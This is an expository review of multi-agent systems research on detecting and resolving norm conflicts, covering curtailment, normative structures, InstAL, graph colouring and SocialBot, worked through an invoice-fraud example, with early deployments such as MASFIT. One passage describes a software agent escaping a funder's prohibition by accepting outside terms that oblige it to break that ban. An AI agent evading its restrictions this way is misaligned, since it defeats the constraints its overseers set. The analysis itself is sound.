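Krachina and Raskin (2008), in *Solving Normative Inconsistencies of Multi-Agent Environment under Ontological Framework*, describe a method for merging roles. It assumes that no simple role conflicts with itself, so a conflict can occur only when someone holds a composite role, made up of several simple ones. The designer translates the norms into logical formulas, and a program derives their consequences by SOL-resolution. If the program derives that the same person both may and may not do something, it has found a conflict, and the norm of the higher-ranked role prevails. In most cases a human has to rank the roles.

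In a computer security example, users may read and create public files but may not downgrade them, while security officers may downgrade files. Every security officer is also a user, so the two roles give an officer contradictory rules about downgrading. Ranking the security officer role above the user role resolves the conflict by letting officers downgrade files.

Krachina and Raskin reply that this conflict comes from treating officers as a kind of user, and that it disappears if the designer describes the two positions separately. That remedy is not available in another of their examples, where a university must insure its workers but need not insure undergraduates, some of whom work for it. For insurance only, they rank the worker's role above the student's, so the university must insure these students.

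In the invoice case, suppose one agent is both clerk and reviewer. The firm ranks the reviewer's role higher and adds the rule that no one can pay without a release. The composite role keeps the clerk's duty to pay on time except where it conflicts with the fraud rule, so the agent waits until day 35. The ranking covers every conflict between the two roles, whereas a weight in MOISE-Inst applies to a single norm. If the firm gives the roles to two agents, neither holds a composite role, so the method does not apply.

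Krachina and Raskin identify two further limits. The method requires norms to reduce to simple statements about what someone must, may or must not do, so a duty either to pay or to notify the supplier could cause trouble. It also has no systematic way to recognize when two documents use different words for the same thing, such as "pay" and "settle".

### Norms with variables

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, write a norm, in slightly rearranged notation, as

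⟨X(*α*:*ρ*, *φ*) ∘ Γ, *t*d, *t*a, *t*e⟩

Here X is O for an obligation, P for a permission or F for a prohibition. The norm applies to agent *α* in role *ρ* and concerns the action *φ*. Γ is a set of constraints on the variables, such as *D* ≤ 30. The three times are when someone declared the norm, when it takes effect and when it expires.

A norm's constraints determine its scope, the set of acts it covers. In one example, an obligation to place a sensor covers grid positions with *x* from 10 to 50 and *y* from 5 to 45, and a prohibition covers *x* from 5 to 60 and *y* from 15 to 40. These ranges form two rectangles on the grid, and the norms conflict where the rectangles overlap.

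The notation has no place for a condition such as "if the bank details have changed", so separate rules add norms to the set when something happens. *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, by Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that responds to a sale by obliging the buyer to pay within five clock ticks. In the invoice case, one rule would add the duty to pay when a manager approves the invoice on day 20, and another would add the prohibition when the supplier changes its details on day 25. The program cannot find the conflict before day 25 because it does not yet have the prohibition.

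### The invoice case, step by step

The test for a conflict compares the agent, the role and the action. Suppose for now that the firm has given the reviewer a duty to release the money in time, so both norms concern the same role and action. *S*, *I* and *D* stand for the supplier, the invoice and the day of release. The supplier is number 8 and the invoice is number 17.

Duty: ⟨O(*A*:*R*, release(*S*, *I*, *D*)) ∘ {*R* = reviewer, *S* = 8, *I* = 17, *D* ≥ 20, *D* ≤ 30}, 20, 20, 30⟩

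Ban: ⟨F(*A*′:*R*′, release(*S*′, *I*′, *D*′)) ∘ {*R*′ = reviewer, *S*′ = 8, *D*′ ≥ 25, *D*′ ≤ 34}, 25, 25, 34⟩

The program runs three tests:

1. It looks for a substitution that makes the two expressions identical, which logicians call unification. It finds *σ* = {*A*′/*A*, *R*′/*R*, *S*′/*S*, *I*′/*I*, *D*′/*D*}, which replaces each variable in the ban with the matching variable in the duty. If one norm had concerned "pay" and the other "release", no substitution would have worked.
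2. It applies *σ* and pools the constraints. Releasing invoice 17 on any day from 25 to 30 satisfies all of them.
3. It compares the periods in which the norms are in force. The duty runs from day 20 to day 30 and the ban from day 25 to day 34, so they overlap.

The norms pass all three tests and therefore conflict. The program now settles the conflict by curtailment, which narrows one norm until the two no longer overlap. It makes one copy of that norm for each constraint in the other norm, and adds the opposite of that constraint to the copy. It then discards any copy that no act could satisfy. If the program narrows the ban, it gets these copies:

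| Constraint in the duty | Added to the ban | What the copy forbids |
|---|---|---|
| *R* = reviewer | *R* ≠ reviewer | Nothing; discarded |
| *S* = 8 | *S* ≠ 8 | Nothing; discarded |
| *I* = 17 | *I* ≠ 17 | Releasing the supplier's other invoices on days 25 to 34 |
| *D* ≥ 20 | *D* < 20 | Nothing; discarded |
| *D* ≤ 30 | *D* > 30 | Releasing any of the supplier's invoices on days 31 to 34 |

Together, the two surviving copies of the ban forbid everything the original did, except releasing invoice 17 on days 25 to 30. The reviewer can now pay the invoice on time, but the account may belong to a fraudster.

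If the program narrows the duty instead, only one copy remains, with the added constraint *D* < 25, so the reviewer must release invoice 17 between day 20 and day 24. The two norms no longer conflict, but it is already day 25 and the reviewer cannot fulfil the narrowed duty, which will expire on day 30 as a violation. Curtailment only removes acts from a norm's scope, so it cannot produce the norm the firm needs, a duty to pay on day 35.

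Narrowing the duty works well when the supplier gives notice. If the supplier announces on day 21 that it will change banks on day 25, the firm can add the ban immediately. The narrowed duty then requires the reviewer to release the money by day 24, which the reviewer can still do.

All this works only if the designer has made the day one of the action's variables. Curtailment adds constraints but does not change the dates at the end of a norm. If those dates were the only record of the days, narrowing the duty would delete it, and narrowing the ban would exempt invoice 17 for all 10 days.

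### Duties that multiply or disappear

Vasconcelos and colleagues assume for simplicity that a norm applies to every value its variables can take. This suits prohibitions such as the fraud rule, which forbids a release on each of the 10 days, but not the duty to pay, which requires one release on a day the reviewer chooses. In *Managing Conflict Resolution*, Kollingbaum and colleagues acknowledge that obligations normally work like the duty to pay and that their assumption limits where the method applies.

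If the invoice were due on day 40, narrowing the duty to avoid days 25 to 34 would split it into two duties, one for days 20 to 24 and another for days 35 to 40. The reviewer would then have to release the same invoice twice, whereas splitting a prohibition this way does no harm. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues recognize this problem in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints* and conclude that such cases need a way to state that one norm or the other applies.

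Curtailment can also delete a duty entirely. Suppose the firm forbids all releases on days 20 to 24 while it closes its accounts. The reviewer could obey either this freeze or the fraud rule and still release invoice 17 by day 30, but could not obey both and do so. The detection methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed in 2017 could find conflicts only between two norms. Curtailment handles the three norms one pair at a time. If the firm always narrows the duty, the freeze first reduces it to days 25 to 30, and the fraud rule then removes those days too. No copy of the duty survives, so the program deletes it, and the supplier goes unpaid without anyone having violated a norm.

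### Conflicts between different actions

The program needs domain axioms from the designer to find conflicts between norms on different actions. The axiom *φ* → *φ*₁ ∧ … ∧ *φ*ₙ means that doing *φ* involves doing each of *φ*₁ to *φ*ₙ. The program applies any norm on *φ* to each of these actions and checks the resulting norms for conflicts. It repeats this if one of the actions has its own axiom.

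In the main example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, the commander of team A must evacuate stranded aid workers from grid position (40, 50). Evacuating them involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter there and lifting them out. The weather is bad, and another norm forbids flying helicopters in bad weather. The axiom turns the duty to evacuate into a duty to fly, and the program finds that this duty conflicts with the ban.

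Passing norms on in this way is sound for obligations but gives wrong results for prohibitions, which the definition also covers. Someone forbidden to evacuate the workers may still gather intelligence about them. If a firm's axiom listed checking the bank details as part of paying, a ban on paying a supplier would also forbid the clerk to check that supplier's details. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that preparing the axioms is not trivial. A missing or badly chosen axiom will make the program overlook real conflicts or report false ones.

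### Conflicts through delegation

The invoice case above gave the reviewer a duty to release the money. In the original version, only the clerk has a duty, and it concerns paying. A domain axiom can relate paying to releasing, but the program still finds no conflict because the norms belong to different roles. The test requires both the agents and the roles to match, so the program finds no conflict even when one agent holds both roles. Unless a norm leaves the role open, the method therefore misses the conflicts that Cholvy and Cuppens studied.

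A delegation axiom closes this gap. It relates an action by the holder of one role to an action by the holder of another:

pay(*S*, *I*, *D*) by *A*:clerk → release(*S*, *I*, *D*) by *A*′:reviewer

With this axiom, the clerk's duty to pay invoice 17 by day 30 gives the reviewer a duty to release it by the same day. The program can then find the conflict even when two agents hold the roles, a case that ISLANDER and MOISE-Inst had no check for. The designer still has to know that the clerk depends on the reviewer, but does not have to foresee a change of bank details shortly before a due date.

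To use the axiom, this firm's designer would have to place the clerk above the reviewer, because the method accepts a delegation only from a higher role to a lower one. An auditor would probably object, because the same order of roles can decide whose norms prevail. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that their definition still needs a way to detect loops, in which a norm passes from role to role and back again.

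Delegation can change whom an agent answers to. In a military example, a commander orders a lieutenant to carry out reconnaissance. The lieutenant delegates intelligence gathering to a sergeant, who still answers to the commander. The sergeant delegates the interviews to a soldier, who answers to the sergeant. If the norm with higher authority prevails, a lieutenant's ban on interviews would override the soldier's duty to conduct them, even though that duty began as the commander's order.

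### Adding and removing norms

Vasconcelos and colleagues give an algorithm, adoptNorm, for adding a norm to a set that has no conflicts. It compares the new norm with each existing one. When it finds a conflict, it narrows the existing norm if there is a policy for doing so. Otherwise, it narrows the new norm and checks the resulting copies against the existing norms in the same way, until no copies are left to check.

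They argue that the algorithm always terminates, and that the final set of norms is free of conflicts if the original set was. The algorithm resolves each conflict by narrowing one norm so that the two no longer overlap. Narrowing cannot create a new conflict, because it only reduces what a norm covers. A firm whose rules already conflict would have to start with an empty set and add the rules one at a time.

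The number of copies the program produces depends on which norm it narrows. Suppose a new norm conflicts with *n* existing norms, each with *c* constraints. If the program narrows the new norm every time, the first conflict produces *c* copies, the second can split each of those into *c* copies, and so on, up to *c*ⁿ. With 10 existing norms and 5 constraints each, that is up to 9,765,625 copies. If the program narrows the existing norms instead, and the new norm also has 5 constraints, it produces 50.

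Vasconcelos and colleagues think the worst case is unlikely because a new norm will rarely conflict with all the others. The invoice case supports this view, since most of the copies were contradictory and the program discarded them. They also suggest limiting the number of copies, or dividing the norms among separate activities so that each set stays small.

The program can also undo a curtailment. It records the set of norms before each addition. To remove a norm, it restores the set recorded before that norm was added, then adds all the later norms again. Suppose the program has narrowed the duty to days 20 to 24, and on day 26 the firm discovers that the change of bank details was a typing error. Removing the ban restores the duty to its full length, and the reviewer can still release the money by day 30. In the worst case, removing a norm also takes an exponential amount of computation.

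### Choosing which norm gives way

A policy describes two kinds of norm and states which one the program should narrow, possibly under a condition. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention three principles that lawyers use to decide which norm prevails: the later one, the one from the higher authority, or the more specific one. They write policies for the first two.

Letting the later norm prevail is easy to automate, but it makes the outcome of the invoice case depend on the order of events. Suppose the supplier still changes its details on day 25, but a manager approves the invoice on day 26. The duty is now the later norm, so the program narrows the fraud rule.

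| Policy | Approval on day 20, change on day 25 | Change on day 25, approval on day 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The later norm prevails | Fraud rule prevails | Due date prevails |
| No policy, so the program narrows the new norm | Due date prevails | Fraud rule prevails |
| Always narrow the prohibition | Due date prevails | Due date prevails |
| Always narrow the obligation | Fraud rule prevails | Fraud rule prevails |

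The risk of fraud is the same in both columns. A firm that forgot to write a policy would get the dangerous result in the original case, because the fraud rule is the new norm. In an earlier version of the method, Vasconcelos and colleagues always narrowed prohibitions to leave agents as much choice as possible. According to Kollingbaum and colleagues, the related SCIFF framework always gives priority to what should not happen. That would suit this firm but also let a trivial prohibition override an urgent duty.

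Authority doesn't settle the conflict if the finance manager issued the duty, the risk manager issued the ban, and neither outranks the other. The program would then narrow whichever norm arrived later. It is also unclear which norm is more specific. The fraud rule is a narrow exception to the general practice of paying on time, but in the program the duty covers only one invoice and the ban covers all the supplier's invoices.

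*A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies* says that existing approaches rely on a static, predefined order to decide which norm should prevail. Such an order records someone's judgement about which norm matters more, and the program cannot check that judgement.

The program also has no record of a norm's purpose, so it cannot tell whether a narrowed norm still serves it. In the rescue, narrowing the flight ban lets a helicopter fly to position (40, 50), although bad weather makes the flight unsafe. Team A could instead ask team B, whose helicopters the weather does not affect, but team A would then have to share intelligence about the position. Another norm forbids this, and the program can narrow that norm instead of the flight ban. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the choice to team A. A finance manager could use the program in the same way on day 25. The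 manager would see that one narrowed norm allows a payment to the new account and the other sets an impossible deadline, and might telephone the supplier instead.

Leaving the choice to the program is riskier when an agent can take on new obligations. In an example from Kollingbaum and colleagues, a research project's contract with its funder forbids anyone to publish data. The project's agent needs an analysis and can use a free public service, whose terms oblige users to publish their data. If the agent chooses that service, the program narrows the funder's ban until it no longer covers anything, then removes it. An agent could escape other prohibitions in the same way, by accepting terms that oblige it to break them. A firm could prevent this with a policy against narrowing its own prohibitions in favour of an outsider's terms, but it would have to write that policy before the agent accepted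 any such terms.

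## Norm conflicts across activities and institutions, 2007 to 2026

Curtailment, which narrows one of two conflicting norms, works on a single list of norms. But related actions can happen in separate activities, as when a supplier changes its bank details in one, a manager approves its invoice in another and a clerk prepares payments in a third. From 2007, some of the researchers behind electronic institutions and curtailment gave each activity its own list, with rules for transferring norms between lists. Other researchers looked for conflicts between whole institutions, each with its own rulebook.

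### Carrying norms from one activity to another

In *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (2011), Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues object that a central list of norms slows down every activity that depends on it and stops the whole system if it becomes unavailable. AMELI avoids a central list by having each agent's governor handle that agent's norms. They say, however, that such norms can refer only to the agent's own actions, so one agent's message cannot create a duty for another. If so, the clerk's duty to pay would work in AMELI only if the clerk itself recorded the manager's approval.

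Their alternative is the normative structure, which Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues (2007) had proposed in *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems*. Each activity, or scene, has a normative state, which lists the messages agents have sent there and the norms in force. Rules called normative transitions connect these states. When certain messages or norms are present in one or more activities, a rule adds a norm to an activity or removes one.

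The main example is a marketplace with separate activities for negotiation, payment and delivery. If a seller has accepted an offer in the negotiation activity and the buyer has paid in the payment activity, a rule creates a duty in the delivery activity for the seller to deliver the goods. One duty can also create another. When a seller must deliver copper, a second rule obliges a distributor to supply the seller, and a third obliges a manufacturer to supply the distributor.

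The invoice case needs three rules:

| If this happens | Add this to the payment activity |
|---|---|
| A manager approves an invoice in the approval activity | The clerk must pay the invoice |
| The clerk has a duty to pay an invoice | The reviewer must release the money |
| A supplier changes its bank details in the records activity | The reviewer must not release money to that supplier |

The second rule serves the same purpose as a delegation axiom, but the designer does not have to rank the clerk above the reviewer. The third improves on the payment scene in an electronic institution, where somebody had to report the change in that scene.

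### Exceptions instead of copies

When a rule adds a norm to an activity, a program compares it with the norms already in force there, using the same substitution test as curtailment. If an obligation and a prohibition match, the program attaches the substitution to the prohibition as an exception. Suppose an agent owes another agent 2 euros for item 1 and 20 euros for item 10, and a new norm forbids it to pay that agent for anything. The program adds the prohibition with two exceptions, so the agent can still pay both debts.

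This takes one pass through the list, so the work grows linearly with the number of norms, whereas with curtailment it can grow exponentially.

The published program always narrows the prohibition and leaves the obligation intact. In the invoice case, it would exempt the payment that the fraud rule should stop. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that designers can use the same mechanism to narrow obligations instead.

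The program may not detect this conflict, because it treats the time limit as part of the message. The reviewer must release the money by day 30 but must not release it until after day 34. No substitution can make 30 and 34 identical, so the test, taken literally, finds no conflict. A designer could give the ban no end date and add a rule that lifts it after 10 days. Vasconcelos and colleagues list deadlines among the features they still wanted to handle.

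The program also compares norms within only one activity at a time. If the duty to release were in the payment activity and the ban in a separate fraud-control activity, it would find no conflict in either. The designer therefore has to write rules that bring both norms into the same activity.

Vasconcelos and colleagues designed AMELI+ to run normative structures. AMELI+ extends an architecture from García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Vasconcelos (2007), *A Distributed Architecture for Norm Management in Multi-Agent Systems*. It adds normative managers, programs that apply the transition rules, while the scene managers settle conflicts within their own activities. A designer can use one normative manager for all the rules or one for each rule, and can run them on different machines. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this will let the design scale well, but report no measurements.

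All these checks happen while the system is running, so the program would find the invoice conflict on day 25 at the earliest. Ensuring freedom from conflict at design time is computationally intractable in general, according to a proof by Gaertner's group that Santos and colleagues report. The group translated normative structures into coloured Petri nets, a standard model of systems in which many things happen at once, and used known results about these nets. A firm with three activities and a dozen rules might still manage a complete check beforehand.

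### Two rulebooks for the same act

A firm may also have to follow rulebooks that different people wrote for different purposes. *Legal conflict detection in interacting legal systems* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013) describes companies as normally operating under several jurisdictions at once, and uses European privacy law as its case study. In *Detecting conflicts in legal systems* (2013), the same researchers argue that people usually need to know only whether two legal systems would treat a particular course of action differently, not every difference between the systems.

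In the method Santos and colleagues describe, a designer writes each institution's rules in InstAL, a language for specifying how events change institutional facts, such as whether an agent has permission to do something. Software translates these rules into a logic program, which generates the possible sequences of events. It reports a conflict if a sequence makes the same fact true in one institution and false in the other.

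Suppose the accounts department and the fraud-control department are two institutions, and the fact in question is whether the reviewer may release the money for an invoice:

| Events so far | Accounts rules | Fraud-control rules | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approves the invoice | permitted | permitted | no |
| Manager approves; supplier changes its bank details | permitted | not permitted | yes |
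| Manager approves; supplier changes its bank details; 10 days pass | permitted | permitted | no |

The search finds the conflict before any supplier has changed its bank details. The norm-consistency test for electronic institutions missed it because one compliant dialogue was enough to pass, whereas this search looks for any sequence of events that leads to a conflict. The designer has to list a change of bank details as a possible event but need not foresee the conflict.

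The number of sequences grows quickly with their length, so 10 possible events give 100 sequences of two events and a million of six. The method also finds only direct conflicts, in which both departments' rules are about the same act. If the accounts rules covered only paying and the fraud rules only releasing, the program would miss any conflict between them.

### Repairing the lower-ranked rulebook

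*A model-based approach to the automatic revision of secondary legislation*, by Li, Balke and colleagues, covers the next step, proposing a repair. Conflicts can arise, for instance, when legislators revise a superior law but leave the regulations under it unchanged.

The repair uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that can revise logical rules to fit given examples. The program treats each conflicting sequence of events as an example of what must not happen. It then searches for revisions to the lower-ranked institution's rules that remove the conflict, and chooses the one with the fewest changes. According to Santos and colleagues, the method finds every solution, and each solution is guaranteed to remove the conflicts.

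This repair lasts longer than curtailment, which would have to narrow a norm again for the next invoice. If fraud control ranks above accounts, the program could add a condition to the accounts rules so that they permit a release only when the bank details are at least 10 days old. That condition would remove the conflict, so the program would have no reason to add a new due date for the delayed invoice, and someone in the firm would still have to decide when to pay the supplier.

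The repair also requires one rule-making body to rank above the other. Parliament outranks a ministry, and a board can rank one department above another. When a company is subject to conflicting laws in two countries, neither country outranks the other and the company cannot revise either law, so it can only use the method to detect the conflict in advance.

### What the 2017 survey found

Santos and colleagues compare 21 approaches in their main summary table, and describe 16 ways of detecting norm conflicts and 18 ways of resolving them. They sort the methods by whether each one works before the system starts or while it runs, and by whether it finds only direct conflicts or also indirect ones, which depend on how different acts or agents are related. Most resolution methods rank the norms, and the others change one of them.

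Few of the methods examine relations between roles. Two lines of work derive an agent's norms from the roles it plays: the merging of roles by Cholvy and Cuppens, and the Conflict Checker, a Java program that da Silva and Zahn introduced in 2014. The program passes norms down through an organization. In the survey's example, a permission that applies to a university reaches one of its institutes, then the institute's professors, and finally a professor named John.

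A later version of the Conflict Checker also lets the designer declare that one act is a precondition of another. This suits the invoice case, because paying depends on releasing. If one agent were both clerk and reviewer, the program could apply both roles' norms to that agent and compare them. But norms in these versions start and end on set dates, and nobody knows in advance when a supplier will change its bank details.

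Günay and Yolum (2013) compare commitments within a role and between roles. One of their examples is a reviewer with nearly the same two duties as the reviewer in OMNI. Their test detects a conflict between these duties because both can apply to the same paper.

Apart from the restriction to pairs of norms, the survey identifies several gaps:

- To find indirect conflicts, every method relies on the designer to specify how acts and agents are related.
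- Most methods that both find and settle indirect conflicts work only within one particular architecture.
- Many publications leave out the algorithm or parts of it, so Santos and colleagues could not confirm how much computation it needs.
- None of the work deals with the ethical side of choosing between norms.

Santos and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. They recommend four methods, including the Conflict Checker, to system developers because these have working software and published algorithms.

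### The calculus of 2024: inheritance and timing

Olson and colleagues' defeasible deontic calculus (2024) infers what a person wants from a series of instructions that may contradict one another. It extends a duty to the acts that the duty entails, and a ban to more specific acts, so someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables either. A later instruction can cancel these inferences.

Olson and colleagues use the calculus to argue that the principle of preferring the more specific norm is misleading. Suppose someone says "You must cook on Monday" and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning." The listener can follow both instructions by cooking something else, so the ban on vegetables holds without any need to prefer the more specific norm. Where two instructions do conflict, the later one prevails, even if it is more general. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that this argument depends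 on accepting the inheritance of duties and bans.

The firm in the invoice case would have to keep track of when it issued each policy. If it wrote the fraud rule after the payment rule, the fraud rule would prevail whenever both applied. If the finance department later reissued the payment rule, even with the same wording, the calculus would treat it as a new instruction and the reviewer would have to release the money. The calculus also does not record which role an instruction is for, so it cannot distinguish the clerk's duty from the reviewer's. Olson and colleagues proved twelve theorems about how the calculus settles conflicts but had not yet tested it in a working system.

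### Colouring a graph of conflicts

Joyce's master's dissertation, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2020, online January 2025), proposes a method that works with different policies for ranking norms. The method represents each norm as a point, draws a line between any two that conflict, and colours the points so that conflicting norms never share a colour. It then scores each colour under the firm's chosen policy, such as preferring norms from a higher authority, and keeps the norms of the best-scoring colour. The firm can change the policy by replacing only the scoring formula.

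Joyce proved that the norms the program keeps always form an admissible set, which in argumentation theory means that they do not conflict with one another and that they attack every norm that attacks them. Since Joyce treats every conflict as mutual, each norm already attacks its own attackers, so the proof guarantees little more than that the norms the program keeps do not conflict.

Some of the scoring formulas seem to be reversed. The formula for preferring later norms gives points to the earlier norm in each conflict, and the one for preferring specific norms favours those with fewer conditions. In Joyce's example, one norm forbids eating with your fingers and another requires it for asparagus, and the second formula would favour the general ban.

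Scoring whole colours can also discard an important norm. Suppose a firm has three unrelated conflicts:

| Higher-ranked norm | Colour | Lower-ranked norm | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud rule | red | Due date | blue |
| Norm A | blue | Norm B | red |
| Norm C | blue | Norm D | red |

This is a valid colouring. If a norm gets a point for outranking a norm it conflicts with, blue scores 2 and red scores 1. The program keeps the blue norms and drops the fraud rule, even though the fraud rule outranks the only norm it conflicts with.

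Joyce tested two versions in simulations with 16 norms and randomly chosen conflicts. Choosing the colour with the most norms kept more norms than dropping them at random, but fewer than the best method in earlier work by Oren and colleagues. Two other versions narrow the lower-scoring norms instead of dropping them. Joyce expected these to perform better but did not test them.

### Norms that change while an agent plans

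Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, apply related rules in SocialBot, a dialogue agent that people use through Microsoft Teams. Users tell SocialBot what they like and who may know about it. Before it answers a question about someone's preferences, it works out from everything that person has said whether the answer is permitted. Users can therefore change their minds at any time, and the program never has to rewrite or delete a norm.

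SocialBot treats sharing as forbidden unless the person has permitted it. A later ban that covers everything in an earlier permission cancels that permission. A ban that covers only part of a permission overrides that part, whichever came first. In one test, Plato forbids SocialBot to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then permits it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer.

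In planning, the method treats an obligation only as a permission. If the firm tells an agent that it must pay an invoice, the agent may pay it but needs some other reason to do so. The method would not count a late payment as a violation.

The wording of the fraud rule also affects the outcome. In this method, a norm has a context, which determines when it applies, and a behaviour, the act it governs. Suppose the firm permits the release of approved invoices. If it forbids releases in the context of a recent change of bank details, both norms govern the same behaviour and the later one prevails. If it instead forbids a narrower behaviour, releasing money to a recently changed account, the ban prevails in either order. The two versions mean the same to a human reader, but only the narrower ban would still prevail if the firm later reissued its payment policy.

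A plan can also become out of date while the agent carries it out. The program checks the norms before a plan starts, so if a supplier changed its bank details between two steps, the agent would notice only if the designer had added another check.

Olson and colleagues proved four theorems about the new rules and tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, all of which it answered correctly. The dialogues covered the different types of conflict, but only for one kind of act, sharing preferences. The method also follows only one person's norms at a time. It could track a finance manager's changing payment rules but not weigh them against a risk manager's rules.

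## Use in working organizations before language models, 2002 to 2022

Most systems that researchers built with these frameworks were prototypes or simulations. The main exception is MASFIT, an electronic institution for buying fish, which reached real auction houses in Catalonia. Two other systems in the literature, an insurer's knowledge-sharing site and Mexico's federal procurement system, had real users, but neither ran on any of the frameworks.

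| System | Purpose | Built with | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| KennisNet | Sharing knowledge within an insurer | Lotus Notes | Project began in 2001; staff hardly used the system |
| Knowledge market | The same | OperA | Prototype with two trading agents |
| MASFIT | Remote bidding at fish auctions | ISLANDER and AMELI | Pilot in two auction houses, then apparently real sales |
| Compranet | Mexican federal procurement | Software older than ISLANDER | Compulsory for federal bodies |
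| mWater | Trading water rights | Electronic institution | Simulation |
| Evacuation system | Coordinating a mayor and firefighters | Situated artificial institution | Prototype |

### Sharing knowledge at Achmea

The best-documented attempt to use OperA in a firm took place at the Dutch insurer Achmea. It followed KennisNet, which Dignum (2002) describes as a support system for Achmea's developers of non-life insurance products. These developers worked in different business units and places. *An agent-mediated approach to the support of knowledge sharing in organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer, 2004) reports that they often took a problem to whoever sat nearby because they did not know who else could help.

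KennisNet combined quarterly workshops with a searchable store of documents, contacts and questions. After about a year, a survey found that members valued the workshops but hardly used the store. They wanted more personal contact before exchanging knowledge. Members with expertise preferred to share it within a trusted group, on terms they could negotiate each time.

*The Role of Dissonance in Knowledge Exchange* (Pumareja and Sikkel, 2005) appears to describe the same system. Its users had enthusiastically helped design it, but a few months after its launch they had almost stopped using it. Pumareja and Sikkel attribute this partly to different ideas about what the system was for and who owned the knowledge. Sharing also challenged the balance of power between the groups.

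Dignum and colleagues then used OperA to design a knowledge market, in which a personal agent would negotiate for each member. In their invented example, Anne gives Bob a report on competitors' prices. In return, Bob comments on the report and later shares a new pricing concept for car insurance. A notary agent registers the contract and assigns a monitor agent to check that both sides keep to it. Members who break their contracts get lower priority in later exchanges.

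Anne's social contract obliges her to publish the knowledge she receives, but a colleague may want to keep details of a new product within a small group. The designer foresaw this norm conflict and avoided it by writing an exception into the contract, which requires Anne to publish only what the owner allows.

The prototype was much simpler than the design. Two agents exchanged descriptions of knowledge through a matchmaker, using points as currency and earning them by supplying knowledge to others. The agents did not negotiate exchanges of favours, so the prototype did not test the individually negotiated terms that KennisNet's users had wanted. Its main purpose was to find out whether freely available agent software could support such a system.

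Dignum and colleagues left user trials, and a comparison with traditional ways of exchanging knowledge, to future work. They acknowledged that there was not yet enough evidence that agent-based systems improved knowledge management. The Achmea case is weak evidence for or against OperA, because the system that staff ignored came before OperA and, in the published account, the OperA system never got beyond a prototype. ALIVE, a European research project that began in 2008, later applied OperA's approach to coordinating web services.

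### Bidding for fish from a distance

Electronic institutions came closer to everyday business. In the Catalan auctions, the price fell by about four steps a second and buyers had to bid in person, so a company needed a representative in every hall. *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that lets software agents bid in several halls at once against buyers who are physically present. The European Union funded a pilot with the auction houses of Tarragona and Vilanova.

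A remote agent might respond too slowly to such a fast auction, so MASFIT divides the work between two agents. The buyer's agent chooses a lot and a maximum price and sends them to a second agent, which belongs to the institution and runs on the auction house's computers. The second agent bids as soon as the price falls to the maximum or below. In one run, a buyer's agent set a maximum of 12.50 euros for a lot of sardines, and the second agent bought three boxes at 12.40 euros.

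The auction houses depended on agreements outside the software as much as on its rules. AMELI cannot make a buyer pay, so the houses relied on contracts and financial guarantees that buyers provided before bidding. Each house also decided which buyers to admit, and its face-to-face auctions continued as before.

Cuni and colleagues tested two buying strategies in simulation, and some users checked whether the agents' bids and purchases were reasonable. Cuni and colleagues do not report how much fish the agents bought or whether the extra competition raised prices.

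It is also unclear how widely buyers adopted MASFIT. In 2004, Cuni and colleagues wrote that it was entering commercial use, but Noriega (2006), in *Fencing the Open Fields*, reported that user tests were still under way. The commercial launch depended on whether MASFIT suited the business model of AUTEC, which supplied the auction equipment. Noriega (2007), in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, called MASFIT a production system but gave no usage figures. It therefore probably handled real sales, but it is uncertain for how long and on what scale.

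### Procurement, water rights and emergencies

Noriega's 2006 paper also presents Compranet, the Mexican government's procurement system, as an electronic institution. The law required federal ministries, agencies and state-owned companies, including the oil company Pemex, to use it for purchases, services and construction. The government introduced it gradually from 1996, and it had all its functions by about 2002.

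Compranet follows a fixed protocol. An agency publishes a call for bids, and suppliers pay for the detailed requirements and can ask questions. The system shows the questions and answers to all participating suppliers. It keeps bids secret until the agency awards the contract, then publishes only the winning bid. It also enforces deadlines and stores copies of the documents for audits and appeals. A successful appeal can force the agency to repeat the process.

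Compranet handled real business on a national scale, but it provides little support for the frameworks because the government had a prototype in 1995, seven years before ISLANDER appeared. Its success suggests that an organization can build roles, deadlines and permitted steps into its software without a general framework.

Noriega also describes an attempt to build such a framework into ordinary company software. Staff and customers would interact through an electronic institution, which would translate their messages into actions in the company's information system. The example was a hotel, and the work was still in progress in 2006.

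mWater, the water-rights market, was a simulation. Garrido, Giret and colleagues, in *mWater, a Case Study for Modeling Virtual Markets*, describe tools that let people and software agents take part in simulated trading and measure how the market performs. *V-mwater* presents a prototype in which irrigators and employees of a river basin authority meet as avatars in a three-dimensional virtual world. The dispute over a water right that its owner sold twice was likewise an illustration, so it does not show that the grievance procedure works among real farmers.

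The designers of MOISE also worked on applications, including the television quiz and the evacuation system. *Situated artificial institution to support the regulation of crisis management*, by de Brito, Thévin and colleagues, applies norms to people who coordinate an emergency response. The researchers collaborated with the Institute of Major Risks in Grenoble, which gave them access to specialists in the field. The resulting system was a prototype, still some way from one that officials rely on during an emergency.

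### The work of specifying an organization

The developers' own accounts suggest several reasons why few organizations adopted the frameworks. One is the work required before any agent could do anything useful. The knowledge market had nine roles, and OperA's method called for a scene for each dependency between them. The designers also had to specify the norms and the routes between scenes. Dignum and colleagues acknowledged that the result was still a conceptual model, not a running system.

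MASFIT had seven internal roles in addition to the buyer's role. Its developers had to program all the staff agents before any buyer's agent could join, and then connect the institution to the auction houses' existing equipment. This effort might be worthwhile for an auction that repeats the same procedure every day, but it would be harder to justify for a small department whose procedures change often.

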